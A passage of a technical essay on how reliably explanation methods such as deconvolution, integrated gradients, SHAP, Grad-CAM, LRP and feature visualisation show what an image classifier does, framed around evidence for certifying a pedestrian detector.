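This looks much like the neuron-to-feature traceability that Cheng and colleagues want, and Zeiler and Fergus showed a random subset of units from each layer rather than picking the easiest to read. But the nine activations shown for each unit are its strongest, and they are a tiny share of its responses to 50,000 validation photographs. A unit whose nine strongest activations all come from dog faces might respond half as strongly to furry slippers, and later layers receive those weaker activations too.

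Zeiler and Fergus also wrote the descriptions themselves, based on what they saw in the pictures. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this a major limitation of visualisation in general, because the interpretation is subjective and usually comes from the people who invented the method. An assessor would want to know whether someone else, given the same nine pictures, would also write "dog face".

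### A redesign based on the pictures

The paper's best practical result is a repair to AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus inspected the network's first two layers and found two faults. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when a system samples an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, which moved its filters four pixels at a time.

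They reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new pictures were cleaner, and the classification error on the validation photographs fell. In the table, a top-1 error means the network's first choice was wrong, and a top-5 error means the right category was not among its top five choices.

| Single network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, as published | 40.7% | 18.2% |
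| AlexNet, as rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

Zeiler and Fergus report an improvement of 1.7 percentage points over the published network. They call it a test result, but it matches the validation figures. The gain is 1.6 points over their own rebuilt version of the network, which is the fairer comparison.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the pictures. The redesigned network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5, because AlexNet had been split across two graphics processors and the new network was not. During training, Zeiler and Fergus also limited the magnitude of the filters' weights after noticing that a few filters dominated the first layer. They did not measure the effects of these changes separately. Anyone can print first-layer filters, so deconvolution was needed only to find the aliasing in the second layer.

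Still, this is a sound way to use such pictures. The engineers saw signs of a possible fault in them, changed the design, and used the error rate to check whether the change had helped. The error rate would be equally good evidence even if the pictures had been misleading. The pedestrian detector has AlexNet's original dimensions, so its developers would have good reason to inspect it the same way.

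### How much the picture depends on the unit

A traceability document needs more than this, because in it the picture is the evidence for what a unit does. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested whether the picture can serve as that evidence.

A deconvolution picture combines the engineer's choice of unit with information saved from the forward pass. This information comes from the photograph and consists of the switches and, for the gradient and guided backpropagation, a record of which ReLUs were on. If the engineer selected the photograph because it activates the unit strongly, the picture will look appropriate for the unit even if the choice of unit hardly affects the picture.

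To separate the two, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph through AlexNet and kept the saved information fixed while changing what they projected back from. They used the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all units. They tested the last pooling layer and the final class scores with deconvolution, the gradient and a method very similar to guided backpropagation. The choice of starting point barely changed the pictures, particularly those from the final scores. They conclude that these methods characterise individual neurons poorly, especially in deep layers.

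In a further experiment, they trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from AlexNet's output, with or without the saved information. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the ReLU records alone. With both, the error fell by another 15%. Although the switches contain only positions and no brightness values, they are evidently enough to recover much of an image's outline.

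Deconvolution was also poor at finding the main object in a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 photographs by passing each method's output to a standard program that separates an object from its background. With AlexNet, the program labelled 75.9% of pixels correctly using deconvolution, 82.8% using the gradient, and 79.0% using the same blob for every photograph. Deconvolution did slightly better than the blob when measured by the overlap between the predicted and true object, with 48.3% against 46.3%.

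Zeiler and Fergus found the grass unit in a customised AlexNet. Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain a copy of that network, and their deconvolutions were less sharp than Zeiler and Fergus's, so their results may not carry over to it exactly.

### Why the photograph reappears

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue mathematically that deconvolution and guided backpropagation partly reconstruct the input image, whichever class the engineer asks about.

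The argument begins with a small network whose weights are random, so that it has learned nothing. It has one layer of filters, a ReLU and a layer that computes class scores. Take a patch of two pixels with values (0, 1), and four filters:

| Filter | Weights | Response to the patch | ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 1) | 1 | on |
| B | (−1, 1) | 1 | on |
| C | (1, −1) | −1 | off |
| D | (−1, −1) | −1 | off |

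Guided backpropagation uses only filters that were on and only positive returning signals. If A and B both receive a signal of 1, the picture is (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2), which is the patch at twice its strength. The picture contains no information about any class. A positive response means that a filter points roughly in the direction of the patch, so adding the filters that were on reproduces the patch, while their differences in other directions cancel.

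With only four filters, unequal signals would distort the result. With many random filters, the differences average out. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *c*, and filters that are off count as zero, the average filter for a patch *y* is

(*c* / √(2π)) · *y* / ‖*y*‖

where ‖*y*‖ is the length of *y*. This is the patch with its overall strength removed. Guided backpropagation does the same for every patch and puts them all back in their places, so an approximate copy of the image appears. Nie and colleagues estimate that filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours require at most about a thousand to bring the error below 0.1. Small filters are essential here. In a network where every unit was connected to every pixel, even 70,000 hidden units produced a worse copy than 64 small filters did in a convolutional one.

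The gradient behaves differently because it keeps negative signals. If A receives 1 and B receives −1, the result is (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0), which does not resemble the patch. A different class would send back different signals and give a different result. In a random network, the gradient picture is noise.

Deconvolution does not check which filters were on. If all four filters receive a signal of 1, their weights add up to (0, 0) and the patch is lost. Max-pooling recovers the patch because the largest activation in a neighbourhood is usually positive, so the switches mostly send the signal to places where the filter was on. Deconvolution then behaves almost like guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues confirmed this on a random network, where deconvolution produced noise until they added a pooling layer.

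In a trained network, this process also filters the image. The first layer mostly detects edges, so patches without edges drop out, and higher layers remove more patches, leaving a partial copy of the image. According to Nie and colleagues, this filtering happens in the convolutional layers and is the same for every class. They argue that all units in the next layer send back nearly the same picture because their weights have similar distributions.

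That last step is the weakest in the argument. Nie and colleagues support it with the weight distributions of two units, but two units can have identical distributions and still have their large weights on different inputs. The claim about trained networks therefore depends mainly on their experiments on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared the pictures that each method produced for two randomly chosen classes. The gradient pictures differed much more than those from deconvolution or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient picture changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed.

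The two critical papers agree about deconvolution and guided backpropagation but disagree about the gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient also hardly depends on the chosen unit, whereas Nie and colleagues call it class-sensitive. This may be partly because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye which region stood out, while Nie and colleagues measured differences pixel by pixel. Two noisy pictures can highlight the same animal and still differ at almost every pixel.

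### What an applicant can still use

The nine strongest activations remain informative, because finding them involves no deconvolution. If all nine photographs show legs, that is some evidence about the unit, and the applicant can print the patches. Deconvolution adds an indication of which part of each patch mattered, and the criticism casts doubt on that indication.

An engineer can check what a deconvolution picture suggests about a unit by changing the image. For the unit that seemed to respond to grass, the engineer would paint over the grass, run the photograph again and read off the activation. Zeiler and Fergus did something similar with a grey square, and the unit's activity dropped strongly when the square covered the region their picture had highlighted. They take this as validation of the other pictures as well, which is a lot to conclude from the few examples they show.

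Pictures of the lowest layers are also more reliable. Springenberg and colleagues produced theirs without switches or an input photograph, so the pictures depend only on the network's weights. But these layers detect edges and simple textures, so pictures of them provide little direct evidence that a network meets a requirement about pedestrians.

For higher layers, the experiment by Mahendran and Vedaldi also serves as a simple control. The engineer keeps the same crop, selects a different unit and makes the picture again. If the second picture also shows legs, the first one showed legs because the crop contained them, and it does not belong in the traceability document as evidence about the unit.

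Guided backpropagation has remained in use despite these weaknesses. In 2023, *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* used a variant to explain the output neurons of a network that works out which way up a photograph should be. The evidence against the method is strongest for output neurons, so pictures like these particularly need checking.

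## Making a heat map for one decision

To support the claim that a person's pixels contribute more to the class score than the background does, the applicant needs heat maps. The six methods below are among the best known for computing them, and they can produce different maps of the same decision even when applied correctly.

Two small functions show why. The product function, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, gives 6 at the input (2, 3). It behaves like a detector that needs two pieces of evidence together, such as legs and a head. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a plateau function, *g* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there. At *x* = 2 it behaves like a detector with more evidence than it needs to reach its maximum output.

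### Gradients and occlusion

The plain gradient is the cheapest method. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the class score *S* near a given photograph by a weighted sum of the pixel values, in which each pixel's weight is its gradient. For each pixel, they take the largest of the three colour gradients, ignoring the sign:

*M*ᵢ = max over colours *c* of |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ,ᶜ|

A heat map for one decision requires only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues made maps for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged them.

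The gradient of the product function is (3, 2). Raising *x*₁ from 2 to 2.1 raises the output from 6 to 6.3, an increase three times as large. The gradient of the plateau function is 0, although removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0. A gradient map can therefore leave out a pedestrian's legs because the detector's response to them has already levelled off.

Occlusion measures the effect of removing something. The engineer covers a patch *p* of the image, runs the network again and records the drop:

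*O*ₚ = *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* with *p* covered)

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability the network gave the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active unit in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. An applicant should therefore not use a picture of the most active unit to explain a decision.

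Setting either input of the product function to zero removes the whole output of 6, so occlusion gives each input a score of 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the output, so they are not shares of it. Occlusion scores can also add up to less than the output. Suppose a detector computes the larger of two inputs, one for each leg, and both are 1. Covering either leg alone changes nothing, so each leg scores 0, even though covering both removes the whole output.

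A square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 25 positions in each direction on a 224-pixel crop, so the map takes 625 forward passes. But occlusion needs no backward pass, so an engineer can run it on the inference model in the car's computer, which may not have software for computing gradients.

### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients to deal with plateaus. The engineer chooses a baseline image *x*′, usually black, and blends it gradually into the real crop. The method averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

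*IG*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

The plateau function has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and a slope of 0 over the second half. The average slope of 0.5 times the change of 2 gives 1. For the product function, the inputs along the path are 2*t* and 3*t*. The gradient for *x*₁ is 3*t*, which averages 1.5, and 1.5 × 2 = 3. The gradient for *x*₂ is 2*t*, which averages 1, and 1 × 3 = 3. The result is (3, 3), which adds up to the output of 6.

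The attributions add up to the difference between the score for the crop and the score for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if the error is too large. This check detects numerical errors but not a poor baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

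SHAP shares out the difference in another way. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the *d* features. If *v*(*T*) is the output when only the features in the set *T* are present, feature *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ |*T*|! (*d* − |*T*| − 1)! / *d*! · [*v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T*)]

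where the sum runs over all sets *T* that do not contain *i*. This is the average amount the feature adds when the features arrive one at a time in random order. In the product function, whichever input arrives first adds nothing and the other adds 6, so each gets 3.

Calculating exact Shapley values for d inputs requires the network's output for all 2ᵈ sets of inputs, which is impossible for 50,176 pixels. An engineer can group the pixels into 20 regions, but that still takes 1,048,576 forward passes. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, usually runs a random sample of the sets and fits a weighted sum to the results. The map then depends on how the engineer drew the regions and, slightly, on the random sample.

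The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, distinguish two main definitions. Under the interventional definition, the engineer replaces the missing region with reference values regardless of what the rest of the image contains. Under the conditional definition, the replacement must be likely given what is still visible. If a crop shows a torso and the legs are "absent", a conditional replacement will usually contain legs again, so the torso gets some of the credit for them. The two definitions agree only when the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring parts of a person are not. The interventional definition is more direct for an assessor who wants to know what the network does with the pixels, although it feeds the network unnatural images.

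Both methods come with proofs that they are the only one with certain desirable properties. Lundberg and Lee prove this for SHAP within a class of additive methods. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar claim for integrated gradients, but others later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaced that claim with four results whose scope is more carefully limited. The two methods can still disagree, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to *x*₁, because it determines the output along the whole path from the baseline, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice somewhat subjective. An applicant therefore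 cannot cite a uniqueness proof to show that a map is the correct one.

### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

The remaining two methods use the network's layers. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in a paper of that name, starts from a late convolutional layer, usually the last. Each unit *k* in this layer has a grid of activations *A*ₖ. The method averages the gradient of the class score over the *Z* positions in the grid to obtain the unit's importance, then adds up the grids:

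*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

*L*(*i*, *j*) = ReLU(Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

The final ReLU removes regions that count against the class. The calculation needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it takes much less computation than occlusion. But the map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 by 14 cells, spaced 16 pixels apart in a 224-pixel image. Enlarging the map smooths the colours but adds no detail. Such a map may separate a person from the road but is unlikely to separate a trouser leg from the kerb beside it.

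Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can also make it highlight the wrong area. Suppose a unit has activations of 4 on the left and 1 on the right, with gradients of −1 and +3. The average gradient is +1, so Grad-CAM gives 4 and 1 and highlights the left. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives −4 and +3, so the left side was lowering the score. According to Sarpong and Commey, a variant called HiResCAM leaves out the averaging for this reason. Another variant, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the coarse map by a guided backpropagation picture, so its extra sharpness comes from a method that partly copies the photograph.

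Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs according to how much they contributed to its sum. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives a common version, the epsilon rule:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + ε · sign(*z*ⱼ))] · *R*ⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is an input activation, *w*ᵢⱼ its weight, *z*ⱼ the receiving unit's sum, and ε a small number, 0.001 in that study, which prevents division by almost zero. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains that the relevance in every layer should add up to the class score. The epsilon rule achieves this only approximately, because ε and the constants in the sums absorb some of the relevance. The method takes about as much computation as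 a gradient.

Other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 receives +3 from the legs and −1 from a railing in front of them. The epsilon rule passes back about 3 and −1. The alpha-beta rule passes back α times the unit's relevance to the positive contributions and −β times it to the negative ones. With α = 2 and β = 1, it passes back 4 and −2. With α = 1 and β = 0, it passes back 2 and 0, and the railing disappears from the map. All three conserve the total. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), the setting α = 2, β = 1 produces sharp, "nice-looking" heat maps, but a map's appearance is a poor reason to choose a setting for a safety argument.

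That paper requires α − β = 1, while *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) requires α + β = 1, so a β of +1 in the first is written as −1 in the second. Engineers can also use different rules in different layers. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), the main drawback of these variants is that users have to adjust the settings, or mix the rules, for each dataset.

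LRP also complicates certification because it can give different attributions for networks that produce the same output for every input, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with two small networks. Sarpong and Commey count LRP as unaffected by such differences for standard rules and certain architectures, so an applicant would have to show that the detector is one of these cases. The problem arises when engineers prepare a network for the car's computer and merge each convolution with the normalisation layer after it. The outputs stay the same apart from rounding, but an LRP map may change. The CLEVR-XAI study treats this merging as one of the settings to test.

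### The question behind each number

The table lists the question each method answers and the computation it needs for one 224-pixel crop. Grad-CAM and LRP have no values for the two small functions because both methods need a layered network.

| Method | Question | Product function at (2, 3) | Plateau function at 2 | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | How fast would the output change if this input rose slightly? | (3, 2) | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
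| Occlusion to zero | How much output would be lost if only this input disappeared? | (6, 6) | 1 | 625 forward passes, as above |
| Integrated gradients from zero | If all inputs grew together from the baseline, how much of the rise would come through this one? | (3, 3) | 1 | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Shapley value from zero | How much would this input add, on average, if the inputs arrived in random order? | (3, 3) | 1 | About a million forward passes for 20 regions, fewer with sampling |
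| Grad-CAM | Where are the units active that, on average, raise the score? | – | – | 1 forward and part of a backward pass |
| LRP | How much of the score reaches this pixel if every layer divides it by the chosen rule? | – | – | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |

The applicant's claim compares the contributions of two regions, so testing it requires numbers that can be added up, such as those from integrated gradients, Shapley values or LRP. An engineer can sum the attributions inside the person's outline and compare the result with the total for the rest of the crop. The gradient map contains only magnitudes of rates of change, so its sum would have no clear meaning. The engineer can test the claim more directly with occlusion, by covering the whole person in one run and the whole background in another.

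### Settings that change the picture

The baseline often has the largest effect. Integrated gradients always gives zero attribution to a pixel that equals the baseline, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. With a black baseline, a pedestrian's black trousers can therefore receive no attribution even if the detector relies on them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible signal, such as a black image or random noise. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which switching from a zero baseline to the average image could reverse the sign of the attribution for most features. They also describe a version that averages over many training images as baselines, which avoids relying on one colour but takes longer.

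Changing the baseline also changes the question being answered. With a baseline of (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), integrated gradients for the product function are (0, 6), because only *x*₂ changes along the path. Sarpong and Commey regard both kinds of answer as valid and object only if someone hides the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one.

Occlusion also requires choosing the size and fill of the patch. A small square may leave enough of a leg visible for the detector to recognise it, while a large one also covers the road. A grey square is almost invisible on pale concrete, but on dark clothing it adds edges that may affect the score. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) blacked out pixels to compare explanation methods and found similar trends with blur, noise and other fills. That is reassuring for comparisons across many images, but an individual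 map can still depend on the fill.

For Grad-CAM, the engineer also chooses which layer to use. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were much worse at distinguishing between classes, so an applicant who uses a layer other than the last convolutional one should explain why.

The output to be explained matters as well. Simonyan and colleagues prefer the class score to the probability when they synthesise an image of a class, because the probability can also rise when other classes lose. Selvaraju and colleagues use the score too, while Zeiler and Fergus plotted probabilities. Elisha and colleagues use probabilities in their measurements because these reflect the model's actual output. For a network that chooses between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", with scores *S*ₚ and *S*ᶜ, the gradient of the pedestrian probability *P* is

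∂*P*/∂*x*ᵢ = *P*(1 − *P*) · (∂*S*ₚ/∂*x*ᵢ − ∂*S*ᶜ/∂*x*ᵢ)

A leg pixel that raises both scores at the same rate gets zero in the probability map, although it clearly supports "pedestrian". The probability map shows what favours "pedestrian" over "cyclist", whereas the score map shows what supports "pedestrian" on its own. Elisha and colleagues argue that a map can mislead readers if they aren't told which of these it shows. They also distinguish between explaining a narrow class such as "husky" and a group such as "dog". A car must brake for pedestrians and cyclists alike, so a map for the whole group of vulnerable road users may be more relevant.

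Some engineers smooth a gradient map by averaging the maps from many copies of the photograph, each with random noise added, a method called SmoothGrad. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network. This is not true of the average of absolute values. If two noisy copies give +2 and −2 for a pixel, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 2. The smoother map is easier to read, but it describes the network's behaviour around the photograph rather than at the photograph itself.

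Finally, the engineer has to turn numbers into colours. If a pixel's three colour values have attributions of +3, −3 and 0, adding them gives 0, while taking the largest magnitude gives 3. Software that scales each map to its own maximum will show the same bright red for a strong influence in one map and a negligible one in another. In one figure, Selvaraju and colleagues use red for evidence in Grad-CAM maps and blue in occlusion maps. The applicant should fix one scale in advance for all maps that an assessor will compare, and print it beside each one.

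### When two maps disagree

According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Disagreement is therefore normal, but it doesn't show how many of the maps were wrong, because methods that measure different things should disagree.

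Agreement between maps can mislead too. Sarpong and Commey note that in a ReLU network without added constants, LRP with the epsilon rule is equivalent to multiplying each pixel by its gradient. Integrated gradients from a black image also give the same numbers, because dimming the whole image leaves the same ReLUs on and the gradient stays constant along the path from black. The three maps are then the same calculation, so they don't give an applicant independent confirmation. Real detectors usually contain added constants, which weaken the equivalence, but the methods remain closely related.

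Suppose a Grad-CAM map highlights a pedestrian's dark legs, while integrated gradients with a black baseline highlight the pale road around them. The assessor can first ask the applicant to repeat both maps for the same output and to try a grey baseline. If the legs now receive attribution, the black baseline probably caused the disagreement. If they do not, the applicant can cover the legs, then the road beside them, then both, using more than one fill each time, and measure the detector's score. These measurements show how the detector responds to those changes, regardless of which map looks more convincing.

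An applicant who tries six methods and submits the map that looks most sensible has selected the evidence by its result. The assessor can prevent this by agreeing with the applicant on the method, baseline and output before anyone makes the maps, and by asking for the results of every method the applicant tried. If the claim holds with one suitable baseline and fails with another, the applicant should report both results and narrow the claim rather than average the maps, which would hide the conflict.

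### Heat maps for transformers

Many newer vision systems use a transformer instead of a convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and describes each with a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others. The attention weights, which add up to 1 for each token, determine how much information it takes from each token. The network computes these weights anyway, so displaying them takes almost no extra computation.

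One layer's weights are not enough to trace the image through the whole network. Attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying their attention matrices *A*, after averaging each with the identity matrix *I* to represent what a token keeps of itself:

rollout = *Â*ₗ · … · *Â*₂ · *Â*₁, where *Â* = (*A* + *I*)/2

In an example with two patches, one shows a leg and the other shows the road. After the averaging, the leg token in the first layer takes 0.9 from the leg patch and 0.1 from the road patch, and the road token takes 0.2 from the leg patch and 0.8 from the road patch. In the second layer, the leg token takes 0.8 from itself and 0.2 from the road token. The leg patch's share in the final leg token is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

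Rollout does not use the class score, so it gives the same map for "pedestrian" as for "cyclist" and does not distinguish information that raises the score from information that lowers it. Sarpong and Commey also cite studies in which quite different attention weights led to almost identical predictions. An attention map can show where information may have flowed, but it cannot support a claim about contributions to a score.

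*xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, describes a method by Chefer and colleagues that combines attention with gradients. The method extends relevance propagation to transformers by passing the score for a chosen class back through the attention and the other calculations in each layer. The heat map therefore depends on the chosen class, unlike one made with rollout, but whoever makes it must again record the propagation rules.

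Nguyen and colleagues consider Grad-CAM and related methods unsuitable for vision transformers because transformers have no spatial convolutional layers. An engineer can still arrange the tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and apply the formula. But attention has mixed information from the whole image into every token, so a bright cell over the legs may reflect something at the edge of the crop. Before accepting such a map, an assessor should therefore ask how the applicant adapted Grad-CAM.

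Occlusion and integrated gradients carry over to transformers more easily, since their formulas use only inputs, outputs and gradients. With a transformer, the engineer can also delete a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. This avoids having to choose a colour, but it is a different way of removing part of the input, so it belongs in the record.

### Models that combine vision, language and action

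Some driving models take camera images and text, and produce a path or a command for the car, sometimes with a written reason. Every method above that uses a class score needs a single number to explain, so the applicant has to choose one, such as the score of the word "brake" or the car's planned speed two seconds ahead. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to words in image captions and to answers about pictures, using the convolutional part of those models. Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient, but a map for one word does not explain the rest of the output.

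A heat map of the image also shows only part of such a decision. If *x*₁ in the product function stands for a person in the image and *x*₂ for an instruction to stop for people, integrated gradients assign 3 to each, so a heat map of the image alone would account for half of the output. The applicant should therefore report how much of the total is attributed to the image, the text and any other input, such as the car's recent motion. Elisha and colleagues mention a later version of the Chefer method for models that process two kinds of input.

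If a model first writes "pedestrian ahead" and then uses those words to decide to brake, the image affects the braking both directly and through the words. An engineer who covers the pedestrian but keeps the original words measures only the direct effect. To measure both effects, the engineer has to let the model write its reason again with the pedestrian covered. The two tests can give very different maps, and an assessor cannot tell which test produced a map unless the applicant has recorded it.

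### A record sheet for the assessor

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices: what counts as absence, the reference or baseline, the path from that baseline, how the input is perturbed, and the rule for passing relevance back. To reproduce a map, an assessor also needs the model, the image and the colouring. The sheet below covers all of these, with invented entries for an integrated-gradients map of the pedestrian detector.

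| Item | What to record | Example entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The claim and the question the map should answer | Does the person contribute more than the background? |
| Selection | How the applicant chose the image, and which other methods it tried | Crop 212 of a random sample of 500; occlusion also run, results attached |
| Model | Exact version, trained or inference model, number format, any merged layers | Trained model 3.2, 32-bit, no merged layers |
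| Input | Original file, crop, resizing and scaling of pixel values; any text or other inputs | File and crop coordinates attached; 224 × 224, values from 0 to 1 |
| Output explained | Class, score or probability, any class for comparison, and the value obtained | "Pedestrian" score, 6.20 |
| Method and software | Name, variant, program version and code | Integrated gradients, straight path; script attached |
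| Absence | Baseline image, fill, or rule for replacing or deleting features | Black image, score −0.10; repeated with grey |
| Method settings | Steps; patch size and movement; layer; LRP rule for each layer, with its sign convention; SHAP regions and number of samples; attention layers and how they were combined; whether written reasons stayed fixed | 200 steps |
| Smoothing and randomness | Number of noisy copies, noise level, signed or absolute average, random seed | None |
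| Display | How colour values were combined, enlargement, treatment of negative values, colour scale and cut-offs | Sum over colours; blue to red, −0.05 to +0.05 for all maps |
| Numerical check | Sum of attributions against the difference in score, where the method promises a match | 6.25 against 6.30, a gap of 0.8% |
| Raw data | The attributions before colouring, and the tolerance for a repeat | Array attached; each value within 0.001 |

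## Assigning a function to a unit or group of units

The pedestrian detector has 1,376 units in its five convolutional layers, so a complete traceability document would need 1,376 entries like "this unit responds to legs". To write each entry, an engineer collects the images that activate the unit most and may synthesise an image that activates it even more. The engineer then scores the unit against labelled concepts and switches it off to see what the network does worse without it. Each step can show that a description based on the earlier steps was wrong.

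### Collecting and synthesising inputs

To collect inputs, the engineer runs a large set of images through the network, records the unit's highest activation in each and sorts the list. The result depends on the set. If none of the images contains a scooter, the engineer won't discover that the leg unit also responds to the upright stem of a scooter. The top of the list also omits weaker responses, so a random sample from the middle is worth checking.

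Feature visualisation does not need a set of photographs. The engineer starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the unit's activation *a*:

*x* ← *x* + η · ∂*a*/∂*x*

where η sets the size of each step. For the edge filter from earlier, with weights −1 and +1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the process ends with a black pixel beside a white one and an activation of 1.

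A picture generated to activate a unit has an advantage over photographs because it contains only what raises the activation, whereas nine photographs of legs, for example, also show the pavement. But Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, note that researchers have kept adding constraints that make the generated pictures more appealing, so some of what a viewer recognises may come from the constraints rather than from the unit.

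### What a synthetic image can establish

Geirhos and colleagues asked what such a picture can guarantee. They argue that if it helps an engineer understand a unit, the engineer should be able to predict the unit's activation for a new image. In their theory, the engineer knows which inputs produce the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. The engineer must then predict the activation for any other input exactly, or within a given error, or at least say whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

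Feature visualisation can give the same result for units that behave very differently. For example, two units might each take a single input *x* between 0 and 1, with their lowest activation, 0, at *x* = 0 and their highest, 1, at *x* = 1. One stays close to 0 until *x* = 0.99 and then rises sharply, while the other rises sharply at once and stays close to 1. At *x* = 0.5, the first is almost off and the second almost fully on. The visualisation doesn't help an engineer tell which unit is which, so the safest prediction at that input is 0.5, as it would be without the visualisation.

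Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the picture guarantees a better prediction than this. Knowing that the function is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, or that it always increases does not help. All three kinds of prediction become reliable only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of one input. The pedestrian detector takes 150,528 input values per crop, so the one-input case does not apply to it.

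This is a worst-case result. Trained units may behave much better than the pair above, and an engineer who has the network can measure the activation for other images. But the theorem shows that the picture alone is not sufficient evidence for "this unit responds to legs", because that claim is mostly about images between the two extremes.

*Don't trust your eyes: on the (un)reliability of feature visualizations* also reports a test of whether a network processes synthetic and natural images alike. The test used Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and images generated for the units in its last layer, each of which represents one class. At every earlier layer, the activations caused by a synthetic image were compared with those caused by photographs of the same class. Similarity was scaled so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The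 synthetic images scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third.

Different activations in the lowest layers would matter little, since those layers detect edges and colours. The low scores in the middle layers are a more serious problem, because researchers have used such pictures to argue that these layers respond to parts of objects. However, the main experiment covers one network, one visualisation method and only output units, so the result may not hold for a hidden unit in the pedestrian detector. An applicant can run the same check on the detector's own pictures. A failure would be evidence against the pictures, though they could still be unreliable if they passed.

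Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations misleading with little or no effect on its accuracy. They recommend using feature visualisation for exploration rather than confirmation, and always together with real images. An engineer can therefore use a synthetic picture to propose the label "legs" in a traceability document, but needs other evidence to support that label.

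### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's judgement with a pixel count. They merged several image collections into a dataset called Broden, with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The algorithm compares each unit with each concept as follows:

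1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
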